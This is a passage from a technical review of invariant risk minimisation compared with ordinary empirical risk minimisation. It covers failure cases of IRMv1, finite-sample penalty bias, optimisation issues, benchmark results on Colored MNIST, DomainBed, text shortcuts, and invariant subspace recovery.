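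Adding environments leads IRMv1 to the right predictor only if the average β is between 0.29 and 0.71. The same kind of average determines ERM's behaviour. When it is near 0.5, the environmental feature barely predicts the label in the pooled data, so the added environments that help IRMv1 here also make ERM rely less on this misleading feature.

### Most of these curves are averages

None of these experiments plots the largest error over many held-out environments against the number of training environments. Aubin and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all average the error over environments, as do Koyama and Yamaguchi in their reruns. Rosenfeld and colleagues use a more severe test, negated means, but they chose a set of reversals rather than searching for the worst environment.

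Some studies measure the worst case or something close to it, but with a fixed set of training environments. Koyama and Yamaguchi drew ten Colored MNIST test environments at random, with the share of misleading colours ranging from 0 to 100%, and recorded the lowest accuracy. With two training environments, the lowest accuracy was 59.2% for IRM and 17.2% for ERM. On an extended version with five training environments, it was 43.0% for IRM and 17.6% for ERM. But that version also adds a second colour cue and changes how the labels depend on the image, so the lower figure for IRM doesn't mean that the extra environments harmed it.

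*What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) uses 19 test environments for several image datasets, with the strength of the misleading cue spaced evenly from 5% to 95%. It reports the average accuracy and the gap between the best and worst environments. The gap shows uneven performance, but it would be zero for a method that is equally bad everywhere, and the average and gap together don't give the worst accuracy.

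The choice between average and maximum error matters most for ERM when the environmental means are centred on zero. In Example 3, with 100 training environments and test environments from the same distribution, ERM's average error in new environments would be about 1.3%, practically the same as the optimal invariant predictor's. The largest error among 1,000 new environments would be about 3%. The supremum would still be 100%, because ERM's weight on the environmental features is small but not zero. Exact IRM would have an error of 1.3% in every environment.

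## Why can invariant risk minimisation do worse than ordinary training?

In most of the failures described so far, IRM ties with ERM rather than doing worse. With too few environments, ideal IRM has the same supremum error as ERM if μ_e is unrestricted, and Rosenfeld and colleagues' non-linear predictor matches ERM far from the training environments. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing models when the mix of data sources changes, cites a similar practical result from Dranker and colleagues, who found that IRM gained little over ERM in natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another).

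IRMv1 is the same as ERM when its penalty weight λ is 0, so IRMv1 can do worse only if the penalty leads training to a worse predictor than the one ERM finds. This happened on the cows-and-camels unit test after longer training.

### IRMv1 can prefer a predictor that IRM would reject

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath and colleagues use the two-feature problem described above as a simplified Colored MNIST. The label y, the invariant feature x₁ (the digit's shape) and the environmental feature x₂ (its colour) are each +1 or −1. x₁ disagrees with the label at rate α and x₂ at rate β, and only β varies between environments. In their main example, α is 0.1, and β is 0.2 in one training environment and 0.25 in the other, so x₁ predicts the label better in both. The loss is half the squared error.

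Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, solved this case by hand. Write the predictor as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β, which are the features' correlations with the label. IRMv1's gradient is zero when

w₁² + w₂² + 2ab·w₁w₂ = a·w₁ + b·w₂.

This can hold for two different values of b only if the terms containing b balance on their own, which gives two conditions:

2a·w₁w₂ = w₂  and  w₁² + w₂² = a·w₁.

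If w₂ = 0, the solutions are the zero predictor and a·x₁, which is the optimal invariant predictor. But the first condition also holds if w₁ = 1/(2a), which gives w₂ = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²)). With α = 0.1, the weights are 0.625 on x₁ and ±0.331 on x₂. The table compares the solution with positive w₂ to ERM and exact IRM.

| Method | Weights on x₁, x₂ | Training losses | Loss at β = 0.9 | Supremum over all β |
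|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.692, 0.246 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| IRMv1, λ = ∞ | 0.625, 0.331 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| IRM | 0.8, 0 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

IRMv1 selects the false solution because that solution has a lower training loss than the invariant predictor. The false solution puts more weight on the misleading feature than ERM does, so its worst-case loss is higher. Raising λ from zero to infinity moves the solution smoothly from the first row of the table to the second, so a stronger penalty makes the worst-case loss higher. The paper gives ERM's loss at β = 0.9 as 0.28, but the predictor it lists has a loss of 0.30.

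IRMv1 accepts this false solution because it checks only whether scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the loss. When both features are +1, the solution predicts 0.956, but the average label is 0.946 in one environment and 0.929 in the other. When x₁ is +1 and x₂ is −1, it predicts 0.294, but the averages are 0.385 and 0.5. The first prediction is too high and the second too low, so rescaling improves one and worsens the other. These effects cancel exactly in both environments. An unrestricted classifier could correct each prediction separately, but the corrections would differ between environments, so IRM's full constraint excludes the solution.

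Lopez-Paz describes the full constraint, for cross-entropy loss and unrestricted classifiers, as conditional independence, meaning that once the features are known, the environment provides no further information about the label. Replacing IRMv1's single number with a complete linear classifier still does not enforce this constraint. Kamath and colleagues proved that, with an unrestricted featurizer, both versions accept the same predictors. Arjovsky and colleagues had left open whether the risk term and the penalty together rule out all non-invariant predictors, and this example shows that they do not.

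The false solutions exist only when a² exceeds 1/2, which means α is below 0.146 or above 0.854. IRMv1 therefore fails here when the invariant feature is very reliable, but succeeds on the standard Colored MNIST, where α is 0.25. With cross-entropy loss, the same failure occurs for α below 0.077.

In this example, the damage is to the model's confidence and not its decisions, because all three predictors in the table have the same sign as x₁ and so misclassify 10% of examples in every environment. Trained networks behaved less predictably. Kamath and colleagues ran 100 random settings on a Colored MNIST with these rates, and IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ERM. IRMv1 did worse when separate parts of the network processed shape and colour, which is closer to the two-feature problem.

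Zhang and colleagues later repeated the experiment in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* and found a clear difference in accuracy as well. IRMv1 averaged 76.9%, with a gap of 27.7 points between its best and worst environments, while ERM averaged 83.1%, with a gap of 13.8 points. Exact minimisation would give both methods 90% in every environment, so imperfect training must account for part of the difference.

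Adding more environments does not remove the false solution, because the gradient is a linear function of β, and if it is zero at two values of β, it is zero at all of them. Extra environments help only by moving the average β towards 0.5, where the false solution has the higher training loss.

### The right invariance can still give the wrong predictor

Even exact IRM can select a poor predictor when several predictors are invariant and their losses vary between environments. Kamath and colleagues constructed an example with two features, each equal to −1, 0 or +1. The first, x₁, takes each value with probability 1/3. The second, x₂, is 0 with probability 1/3 + 2θ and takes each of the other two values with probability 1/3 − θ, where θ depends on the environment and lies between −1/6 and 1/3.

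The label is constructed so that, in every environment, its average is 0.3x₁ given x₁ alone and 0.3x₂ given x₂ alone. Both 0.3x₁ and 0.3x₂ are therefore invariant predictors. The relation between the label and the two features together changes with θ, so IRM can use only one of the features.

When the loss is half the squared error, the predictor 0.3x₁ has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The predictor 0.3x₂ has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, because x₂ is zero more often as θ increases and so carries less information. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects 0.3x₂. But as θ approaches 1/3, x₂ is almost always zero and the loss of 0.3x₂ rises towards 0.5, the loss of a predictor that always outputs zero, so 0.3x₁ has the lower worst-case loss.

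The paper does not compare this result with ERM, but the comparison can be calculated. With training environments at θ = −0.12 and −0.08, ERM uses both features, and its supremum loss is about 0.472. Exact IRM does worse than ERM here, although it identifies every invariance correctly. Choosing the invariant predictor with the smallest maximum training loss would not help, because 0.3x₂ has the lower loss in every training environment.

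Almost any two environments are enough to identify the invariant predictors in this example, but adding more environments with negative θ does not correct IRM's wrong choice. IRM switches to 0.3x₁ only when the average θ in training is positive. A stricter rule would require the joint distribution of features and label to be the same in every environment. This makes the loss the same in every environment and leads to the right choice. The invariant features of the Gaussian model already satisfy this rule, so the problem cannot arise there. However, no predictor can satisfy the rule if class proportions differ between environments.

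Kamath and colleagues also proved more generally that almost any two environments are enough to identify all the predictors that exact IRM should accept. The proof assumes that the inputs and labels have finitely many possible values, and that their probabilities are an analytic function of the environment's parameter, meaning that their values on any short interval determine them everywhere. Two environments can be enough here, even though no finite number is enough for the earlier Gaussian data, because finitely many inputs can be grouped into features in only finitely many ways. For IRMv1's weaker constraint, their general proof needs infinitely many environments.

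If the probabilities are merely continuous, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough. Kamath and colleagues give a family of environments in which only the reliability of x₂ changes within the training range, but the reliability of x₁ starts to change just beyond it.

### Small environments distort the penalty

The results so far assume unlimited data. In practice, IRMv1 has to estimate the gradient in each environment from n examples. Let G be the true gradient and v the variance of the gradient from one example. The average over n independent examples has mean G and variance v/n. The expected square of any random quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, so

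expected value of the squared estimate = G² + v/n.

The naive penalty is therefore too large by v/n on average. If N examples are divided equally among E environments, n is N/E and the excess is vE/N. For a fixed N, the excess grows in proportion to E.

This matters because v differs between predictors. In the earlier regression example, with noise levels s = 10 and s = 20, the rule "predict X₁" has v = 4s², or 400 and 1,600. ERM's solution makes much smaller errors, so its v is about 73 and 148. The table gives the penalty summed over the two environments.

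| Predictor | True penalty | Naive estimate, n = 1,000 | Naive estimate, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM's solution | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| "Predict X₁" | 0 | 2.00 | 0.20 |

With 1,000 examples per environment, the invariant rule has a higher average penalty as well as a higher training error, so no λ would make it score better. Its average penalty becomes the lower one at about 2,600 examples per environment. If 10,000 examples are split equally, half at each noise level, the invariant rule therefore has the lower average penalty with two environments (5,000 examples each) but not with four (2,500 each).

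The bias also favours predictors for which v is zero. These include the zero predictor and a network that fits every training label exactly, since its gradient is zero on each example. The penalty no longer has any effect on such a network. This may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues found that nearly all the IRM methods they tested lost accuracy on Colored MNIST when the network was wider than the usual 390 units per layer.

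Arjovsky and colleagues remove the bias in their code by splitting each environment's examples at random into two halves, computing the average gradient in each, and multiplying the two averages. The errors in the two halves are independent, so the expected product is exactly G². But the product is still noisy and can be negative. When G is zero, its standard deviation is 2v/n, twice the bias it removes. For "predict X₁" at s = 20, with 1,000 examples, the standard deviation is 3.2, while the true penalty on ERM's solution in that environment is 0.34.

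Reshuffling the examples at every training step, as their code does, averages out the effect of the split, but the examples stay the same, which leaves a standard deviation of about √2·v/n. Averaged over E environments with N examples in total, the noise is √2·v·√E/N, so it grows with √E rather than E. The harm comes from dividing the same data among more environments, because if each new environment brings its own n examples, the bias of the naive estimate stays at v/n and the noise in the average penalty falls.

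*Continuous Invariance Learning* (2023) tests this kind of division by splitting the two original environments of Colored MNIST into 4, 8, 16 and eventually 1,024, while keeping the total at 50,000 images. Existing invariance methods performed poorly when there were many small environments. The paper also proves that REx, which penalises differences in risk, can fail once the number of environments exceeds the order of √N, even if each has about √N examples.

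Exact constraints are even more fragile. Kamath and colleagues took three environments with α = 0.25 and β = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, for which IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty finds the invariant predictor. When they changed each rate by at most 0.005 to imitate sampling error, the only solution left was the zero predictor. Each environment adds an equation, but a predictor based on the two features has only two weights to adjust. With two environments, a small change in the rates only shifts the solution, but with three it makes the equations inconsistent, so the extra environment makes the problem worse here.

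A finite λ avoids this collapse only below a threshold, above which the solution drops abruptly to zero. The right λ therefore depends on the amount of data. Ahuja and colleagues instead allow the penalty to be as large as a tolerance ε, and prove that the solution then lies within about √ε of the one with the best out-of-distribution performance.

### Training can end at a poor solution

The predictors with zero penalty can form several disconnected groups, one of which contains the zero predictor. The solution that training reaches may therefore depend on its starting point. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, ran gradient descent from several starting points in a small regression problem with one invariant and one environmental feature. Most runs did not reach the invariant solution.

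They also trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST in which shape gives the right class 90% of the time. Colour gave the right class 100% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test. IRMv1 classified 52% of test images correctly, and ERM 80%. IRMv1 had collapsed to the zero predictor, which gives both classes equal probability. Its loss was 0.69 in both training and testing, as expected for such a model.

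Huh and Baidya then replaced the ordinary penalty with an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a second term that builds up while the constraint is violated. Training no longer needed a huge λ, and IRMv1's accuracy rose to 91%. The environments and the constraint were the same, so the original failure came from the optimisation.

Poor optimisation may not explain every such failure. Xiao and Madhyastha found that IRMv1 did worse than ERM on regression problems with small weights. They checked that gradient descent still reached ERM's exact solution, so the small weights had not made gradient descent unreliable in general.

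Earlier work on Colored MNIST computed each update from all 50,000 images, which Zhang and colleagues argue removes the randomness that helps training escape poor solutions. With batches of about 1,000 images, IRMv1's average accuracy over 19 test environments rose from 67.1% to 68.3%, and the gap between its best and worst environments fell from 3.4 to 2.0 points. The average over seven IRM methods rose from 67.0% to 68.4%. Three techniques designed for large batches helped less than using smaller batches.

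The comparison favours small batches, because the researchers retuned the settings for them but kept the original settings for full batches. Small-batch training also made thousands of updates instead of 500. A naive penalty computed on a batch of b examples has a bias of v/b, which grows as batches get smaller, but other benefits of small batches evidently outweighed this on Colored MNIST.

The ranking of the methods depended on the test environment. In the usual test, where colour indicates the wrong label 90% of the time, a variant called IRM-Game did best of the three methods and IRMv1 did worst. Over all 19 environments, IRMv1 had the highest average accuracy and the smallest variation. Testing in only one environment can therefore be misleading, even when that environment is very different from the training ones.

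Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of training environments. The table gives results for IRMv1 on Colored MNIST.

| Share of misleading colours in training | Average accuracy | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20% | 68.3% | 2.0 points |
| 10%, 15% | 67.4% | 2.8 points |
| 10%, 15%, 20% | 67.1% | 2.4 points |

Adding the third environment did not improve average accuracy over either pair. This is expected in theory, because an environment with 15% misleading colours is an equal mixture of those with 10% and 20%, and so adds no new constraint.

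On two collections of real images, IRMv1 was slightly less accurate than ERM even with small batches. It scored 68.9% against ERM's 70.0% on PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and 62.7% against 63.2% on VLCS (four sets of photographs). Three of the four test environments in each collection were also training environments, so these averages are weak evidence about accuracy in unseen environments.

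Zhang and colleagues' method, BLOC-IRM, fits a separate classifier in each environment, averages them, and penalises the gradient of the result. It reached 69.5% on Colored MNIST and 84.2% in the failure case with α = 0.1, about one point above ERM. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* instead adapts the training environments. On Rotated MNIST, where environments differ in the angle of the digits, this raised IRM's accuracy from 65.8% to 94.2%. On Colored MNIST, it matched the best hand-chosen pair of environments.

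### Conserving a different quantity

Huh and Baidya trace the gap between IRM and IRMv1 to the way IRM enforces invariance. IRM keeps the average label for a given prediction the same in every environment, but only indirectly, by requiring that average to match the prediction. This match is no longer exact when the classifier is restricted to a single number. Huh and Baidya instead propose keeping the average prediction for a given label the same, a method they call MRI, for "mirror reflected IRM". The practical version, MRI-v1, requires the average of prediction times label to be equal in all training environments.

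In the two-feature problem, that average is a·w₁ + b·w₂. It is the same for two different values of b only if w₂ = 0, so MRI-v1 excludes the false solution that IRMv1 selects. For linear predictors the constraint is linear in the weights, so with a convex loss there are no poor local minima.

Huh and Baidya proved that MRI-v1 removes all the environmental features in linear problems if E exceeds d_e and the environments are in general position. The proof doesn't require Gaussian noise or binary labels. It also covers the earlier counterexample with three environments, where unequal variances caused IRM to fail, because MRI-v1 depends only on the means.

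MRI-v1 still needs at least d_e + 1 environments. In the earlier example with two environments and two environmental features, the false direction has the same average output in both environments, so MRI-v1 does not exclude it and returns the same predictor as IRM and ERM. Adding suitable environments fixes this, as it does for IRM. But MRI-v1 has to estimate its averages from samples, so splitting a fixed dataset into more environments inflates its squared penalty too.

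On the version of Colored MNIST described above, with the augmented Lagrangian, MRI-v1 and IRMv1 had almost the same test accuracy (90% and 91%), but MRI-v1's loss was much lower (0.29 against 0.47). Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because a predictor can give the environmental feature some weight without changing its decisions.

MRI assumes that the label and the invariant features have the same distributions in every environment. IRM's original regression example breaks this assumption because the variances of X₁ and Y change between environments. The average of X₁ times Y is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so MRI-v1 rules out using X₁ as the prediction and returns the zero predictor, whereas IRMv1 returns the correct one. The same problem would arise if one hospital had more severe cases than another.

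Huh and Baidya also note that both methods need environments whose data overlap substantially. They consider this overlap lacking in VLCS and in the wildlife-camera pictures of *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, where neither method improved significantly on ERM.

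## When does invariant risk minimisation beat ordinary training?

IRM has its clearest advantage over ERM when a misleading cue carries information about the label that the invariant features lack. ERM then relies on the cue no matter how much data it has, but IRM may learn to ignore it. Ahuja and colleagues made this argument precise by working out how many examples each method needs. They found that the number depends on how the misleading correlation arises.

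### When more data corrects ERM

Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes between environments, but the average label for each input stays the same. Photographs of cows on beaches may be rare in one country and common in another, but their label is "cow" in both. In this setting, ERM and IRM converge on the same predictor if the model class contains the right function and every environment covers the whole range of inputs.

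The two methods also need similar amounts of data. Let H be the number of candidate predictors, L the largest possible loss, and L′ the largest possible gradient with respect to IRMv1's dummy classifier. As before, ε is the tolerance that Ahuja and colleagues allow for IRM's penalty. To come within ν of the lowest possible risk with probability 1 − δ, the following numbers of examples are sufficient:

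ERM: (8L²/ν²) · log(2H/δ)

IRM: the larger of (8L²/ν²) · log(4H/δ) and (16L′⁴/ε²) · log(2/δ)

IRM's second term doesn't depend on H, so its first term dominates when H contains many candidates. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the first term is only 4% larger than ERM's requirement. Both formulas give numbers that are sufficient but may not be necessary, so one method could still do better on a particular dataset.

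By this analysis, IRM has no lasting advantage in the usual example of classifying cows and camels, because the animal alone determines the label. With enough pictures of cows on sand, ERM would learn to ignore the background.

ERM's error persists if the label itself causes the cue, as in the earlier regression example, where X₂ was an effect of Y. It also persists if a hidden *confounder* influences both the label and the cue. In both cases the cue improves predictions in training even when the model already knows the invariant features. For linear models of this kind, Ahuja and colleagues' guarantee that IRM comes within √ε of the invariant predictor holds with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of examples exceeds

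(16L′⁴/ε²) · log(2H/δ).

Halving the distance to the invariant predictor takes 16 times as much data. The first version of the proof contained an error, but correcting it did not change the main findings.

They also proved that the invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case risk for squared error under two conditions. First, the label must have the same mean and variance, given the invariant features, in every environment, so that the invariant predictor has the same risk everywhere. Second, there must be a possible environment in which the other features add no information. No predictor can beat the invariant one there, so none can have a lower worst-case risk. In the earlier Gaussian example, this was an environment with μ_e = 0.

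### What the guarantee assumes

The linear theorem assumes that the label noise has the same variance in every environment, so it does not cover the original regression example. It also requires the set of candidate predictors to include the invariant predictor and exclude predictors close to zero, because the zero predictor would otherwise satisfy the constraint too.

The condition on the environments is the most demanding. For inputs with n dimensions, Ahuja and colleagues require a matrix with one column per environment to have rank n, which is impossible with fewer than n environments. They note that their condition implies the "general position" condition of Arjovsky and colleagues for a featurizer with a single output, which brings the required number of environments to about 2n. If the label is a polynomial of degree p in the invariant features, the required number grows in proportion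 to nᵖ. The theorem therefore shows that a finite dataset is enough once there are many environments, but it does not reduce the number of environments needed.

Ahuja and colleagues discuss the need for overlap between environments only informally, in a dialogue between two students. In their example, photographs and sketches of birds may occupy separate parts of the feature space. They also suggest training a separate ERM model in each environment as a check. If the data overlap and the models disagree strongly, the models are probably using spurious correlations, and IRM may help. The linear theorem needs no explicit overlap condition because a linear function fitted in one region fixes the predictions everywhere else.

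### Two environments on Colored MNIST

Ahuja and colleagues tested their analysis on four versions of Colored MNIST, each with two training environments and one test environment in which the colour cue is misleading 90% of the time. The versions differ in where the cue comes from. In the selection version, a case of covariate shift, the labels are correct and the researchers kept more of the images whose colour matched the label. The table gives test errors averaged over ten trials.

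| Origin of the colour cue | ERM, 10,000 examples | IRM, 10,000 examples | ERM, 60,000 examples | IRM, 60,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 15.8% | 14.8% | 8.2% | 9.6% |
| Confounder | 66.9% | 59.3% | 67.6% | 44.9% |
| Label (the original version) | 74.7% | 60.4% | 72.0% | 32.8% |
| Label and confounder | 62.1% | 51.5% | 59.7% | 32.8% |

These results match the theory. More data helped both methods under selection, but it helped only IRM in the other three versions. IRM needed the extra data there, because it had no clear lead in any of the three with 1,000 examples.

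In the confounded version, IRM's error of 0.45 is far below ERM's, which the paper rounds to 0.7, but it is only slightly better than random guessing (0.5) and well above the best invariant predictor's error (0.25). Ahuja and colleagues suggest that correlations from confounders are harder to remove and need more data. One reason may be how they built the colour cue, which depends on whether the label is among the 25% they flipped at random. Colour alone barely predicts the label and becomes useful only in combination with the digit's shape, so a network has to unlearn an interaction between two features.

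Two training environments can be enough on Colored MNIST because only one cue, colour, varies in how reliably it predicts the label. In the original version, when an image's shape indicates 5–9 but its colour indicates 0–4, the label is 5–9 in 25% of cases in one training environment and 43% in the other, so no single classifier that uses both features is optimal in both environments.

A featurizer could instead merge some of the four combinations of shape and colour. If it merges them by shape, the label agrees with the shape 75% of the time in both environments. Merging them by whether shape and colour agree is also invariant, but the label is then 50–50 in each group, so the grouping doesn't help predict it. Every other way of splitting the combinations into two or more groups gives different label probabilities in the two environments, so shape is the only useful choice left.

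In the linear theory, this problem corresponds to a single environmental dimension, so two environments are enough if the noise is equal. The theorem requires about 2n environments, which would mean hundreds for images, far more than this problem needs. But success here is weak evidence that the method will work on photographs in which background, lighting and camera angle all vary.

The comparison also favours IRM. Every candidate value of λ was at least 10,000, so validation on the training environments could not choose a model close to ERM, as it might have with a wider range. ERM trained for 100 passes over the data, and long training can lead a network to memorise noisy labels. IRM made only 1,000 updates, or about nine passes over the largest training set. Ahuja and colleagues report the error in a single reversed environment, which is a severe test but does not give the maximum error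 over several environments.

Confounding doesn't always give IRM an advantage over ERM. In regression experiments with ten input features and two environments, the squared distance between the learned and invariant weights was 0.59 for IRM and 1.48 for ERM with 50 examples. With 2,000 examples, it was 0.07 for both, because the confounder biased ERM very little.

### Benchmarks with a handful of domains

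IRM has done much less well on real benchmarks. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave all methods the same tuning in DomainBed and found that ERM did about as well as the specialised methods, including IRM. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reprints some of the results. On PACS, with three training domains and one test domain at a time, ERM averaged 85.5% accuracy and IRM 83.5%. On the hardest test domain, sketches, ERM scored 79.3% and IRM 76.1%. On VLCS, IRM was slightly ahead, both on average (78.5% against 77.5%) and on the hardest domain (64.9% against 64.3%).

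A newer comparison, in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), shows larger gaps. It uses ResNet-50 (a standard image network), three random seeds, and DomainBed's validation on the training domains. The table gives the average accuracy on left-out domains.

| Benchmark | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| PACS (four artistic styles) | 83.8% | 81.1% |
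| OfficeHome (everyday objects in four styles) | 66.6% | 58.2% |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 47.2% | 38.7% |
| DomainNet (six styles, many classes) | 41.6% | 30.6% |

*Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reproduces two methods that add an "information bottleneck", a penalty that compresses the features, to ERM and to IRM. Comparing the two separates the effect of the IRM penalty from that of the bottleneck. On two benchmarks with four domains each, the ERM version scored 65.6% and 50.3%, and the IRM version scored 7.5 percentage points lower on both, at 58.1% and 42.8%. The IRM version's worst-domain accuracy was also below plain ERM's, by 5.0 points on one benchmark and 4.0 on the other.

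Ahuja and colleagues offer two explanations for DomainBed's results. The first is that people labelled most of the images by looking at them, so the label's relation to the complete image is probably much the same in every domain, as under covariate shift. The second is that the domains may overlap too little. Either would explain why IRM only matches ERM, but not why it falls 8 to 11 points behind. Having too few environments would not fully explain the gap either, because ideal IRM would then tend to rely on environmental features much as ERM does. The problems with IRMv1's penalty and its optimisation described earlier are more likely causes.

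Better pretraining may leave IRM little to improve on these benchmarks. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) used ERM to train linear classifiers on features from large pretrained models. With the largest CLIP model, trained on image-caption pairs, accuracy on PACS averaged 98.6%, and the lowest for any domain was 95.4%. DINOv2, a smaller model from another family, averaged 87.6%. The paper doesn't test IRM on these features, but no method could raise the largest CLIP model's 98.6% average by more than 1.4 points.

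### Benchmarks with planted cues

IRM does better when researchers give the training data a strong cue that is unreliable in the test data. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, compared the methods using a pretrained ResNet-50, with 20 random settings per method and three seeds. Besides Colored MNIST, they used Waterbirds, in which land birds usually appear against land and water birds against water, and Spawrious, which has generated pictures of dog breeds on different backgrounds. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, meaning the combination of label and cue on which each method was least accurate.

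| Dataset | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 25.1% | 64.6% |
| Waterbirds | 23.7% | 84.4% |
| Spawrious, easy version | 84.1% | 86.2% |
| Spawrious, hard version | 54.9% | 35.2% |

Worst-group accuracy is closer to worst-case error than most measures in this field. If environments differ only in the proportions of the groups, accuracy in any environment is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest one. By this measure, IRM does almost 20 points worse than ERM on the hard version of Spawrious, which pairs each dog breed with several backgrounds and changes the pairings in the test.

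IRM's large lead on Waterbirds is harder to interpret because ERM drew training examples at random, while IRM drew equally from each environment. Three other methods that also sampled equally scored 85% to 86%, so a high score did not require the IRM penalty.

Sampling can have a very large effect on results for this dataset. In one test of Medina and colleagues' own method, drawing equally from every group instead of at random raised worst-group accuracy on validation data from 18% to 86%. Their ERM baseline was also weak and unstable, with a standard deviation of 21 points. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* reports 63.2% for ERM with the same type of network, although it divides the data differently.

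### When the environment changes the label

*Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2026) describes a case where IRM's premise fails. If hospitals use different criteria for diagnosing pneumonia, two patients with identical lungs may receive different labels. In general, no featurizer can then make the relation between features and label the same in every hospital, and adding hospitals would not help. In their simulations, average risk rose as the environment's direct effect on the label grew, especially for IRM.

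Slavutsky and Blei also compared the methods on four laboratory assays from the molecule dataset OGB-MolPCBA, testing on molecules with new core structures. IRM was more accurate than ERM on three assays (86.2% against 81.0%, 65.3% against 64.9%, and 72.7% against 65.4%) but less accurate on the fourth (72.1% against 79.0%). The standard deviations reached 25 points, so the comparison is inconclusive. They aim for good average performance and report no worst-case figures.

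### Building environments for text

Earlier language studies suggest that the choice of environments matters a lot. Grunenwald and colleagues recount earlier findings that IRM had no consistent advantage on WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts. Dranker and colleagues found small gains from IRM when they used genres of text as environments. IRM did better when they built environments that differed in the strength of a known bias.

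Grunenwald and colleagues also built their environments. They trained only a linear classifier on the 768 features of a frozen language model, DistilBERT, so ERM and IRM adjusted the same weights. In each set-up they planted a shortcut, for example by inserting a word that usually matched the label. In most set-ups, the shortcut matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test. The table gives test accuracy for ERM, then IRM.

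| Origin of the shortcut | Helpfulness of book reviews | Topics of news articles | Genres of film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7%, 67.2% | 41.7%, 79.8% | 14.7%, 72.8% |
| Confounder | 50.1%, 63.8% | 24.4%, 69.9% | 62.2%, 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4%, 72.1% | 75.6%, 83.6% | 20.9%, 70.1% |

IRM beat ERM in all nine comparisons, even under selection, where Ahuja and colleagues found no clear winner. One probable reason is that their covariate-shift result assumes the classifier can represent the true relation between text and label, which a linear classifier on fixed features cannot do. The shortcut can then still reduce ERM's training error, even with plenty of data.

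Each set-up has only one test environment, but a complete reversal of the shortcut is the worst case for a model that follows it, if nothing else changes. The ERM baseline trains on the pooled data without balancing the examples.

The number of training environments mattered, and so did the difference between them. When Grunenwald and colleagues kept the average strength of the shortcut fixed and widened the gap between two environments, IRM's test accuracy tended to rise.

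They then tested a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession in online biographies. They resampled the data so that gender matched the typical one for the profession 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, and reversed the correlation in the test data. Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy was 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRM. IRM's lead was larger for similar professions, such as physician and nurse, where the text offers fewer other clues. But on the hardest pair, attorney and paralegal, IRM's accuracy was only 47.1%, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 8.4% for ERM.

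A test with actors' names in film reviews shows a drawback of strong penalties. In the training data, Morgan Freeman's name usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's in negative ones. The table compares ERM with IRM at λ = 100.

| Test reviews | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| No added name | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name matches the sentiment | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name contradicts the sentiment | 57.4% | 67.1% |

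IRM was more accurate than ERM in the worst case, but ERM was more accurate in the other two conditions and overall (73.9% against 70.4%). With λ = 10, IRM's overall accuracy was 74.5%, slightly above ERM's, but IRM was much more sensitive to misleading names than at λ = 100.

All these environments require someone to identify the shortcut first. A developer who knows each person's gender could also balance the training data so that gender no longer predicts profession. Grunenwald and colleagues leave to future work comparisons with group-based methods such as Group DRO, which minimises the largest risk over known groups.

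### Letting the model choose its environments

*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* automates part of this work. The user supplies a family of changes to the data, such as recolouring digits so that colour is misleading for any percentage of them from 0 to 100. The method learns a probability distribution over these percentages together with the predictor. At each step it samples several percentages, creates an environment for each, and calculates the average risk and the IRM penalty across these environments. A further term keeps the distribution close to a chosen starting point to prevent it from collapsing onto a single environment. Without that term, accuracy on Colored MNIST fell from 72.3% to 67.5%.

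The paper reports worst-case accuracy over its test environments but, as with the hand-chosen pair, doesn't train ERM on the same environments. In the learned distribution, colour is misleading about 35% of the time on average, so colour is right about 65% of the time and shape 75%. The best rule for the pooled data therefore follows shape whenever the two disagree, and ideally trained ERM would reach 75% accuracy in every environment without any penalty.

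The adaptive version of IRM made a large gain on Rotated MNIST because it had already trained on every angle in the test. It learned to sample all five angles about equally, while standard IRM trained on digits at 0° and 90° and failed at 45°, 135° and 180°.

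## Can other methods succeed with fewer environments?

In the Gaussian model, two training environments can be enough to find the optimal invariant predictor, however many environmental features there are. IRM needs at least d_e + 1 because changes in means and covariances can offset each other in its constraint. Methods that compare the means or the covariances directly use information that IRM does not use. However, they need the invariant features to have the same distribution within each class in every environment, which is a stronger assumption than having the same relation to the label.

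### Comparing class means

Wang and colleagues first find the directions that contain only invariant features, and then train an ordinary classifier on those. They call this invariant-feature subspace recovery (ISR). Their first algorithm, ISR-Mean, has four steps:

1. Average the inputs of the positive examples in each environment.
2. Apply principal component analysis to these E averages, to find the directions in which they vary.
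3. Keep the d_c directions in which they vary least (with unlimited data, not at all).
4. Project all the data onto those directions and train a linear classifier with ERM.

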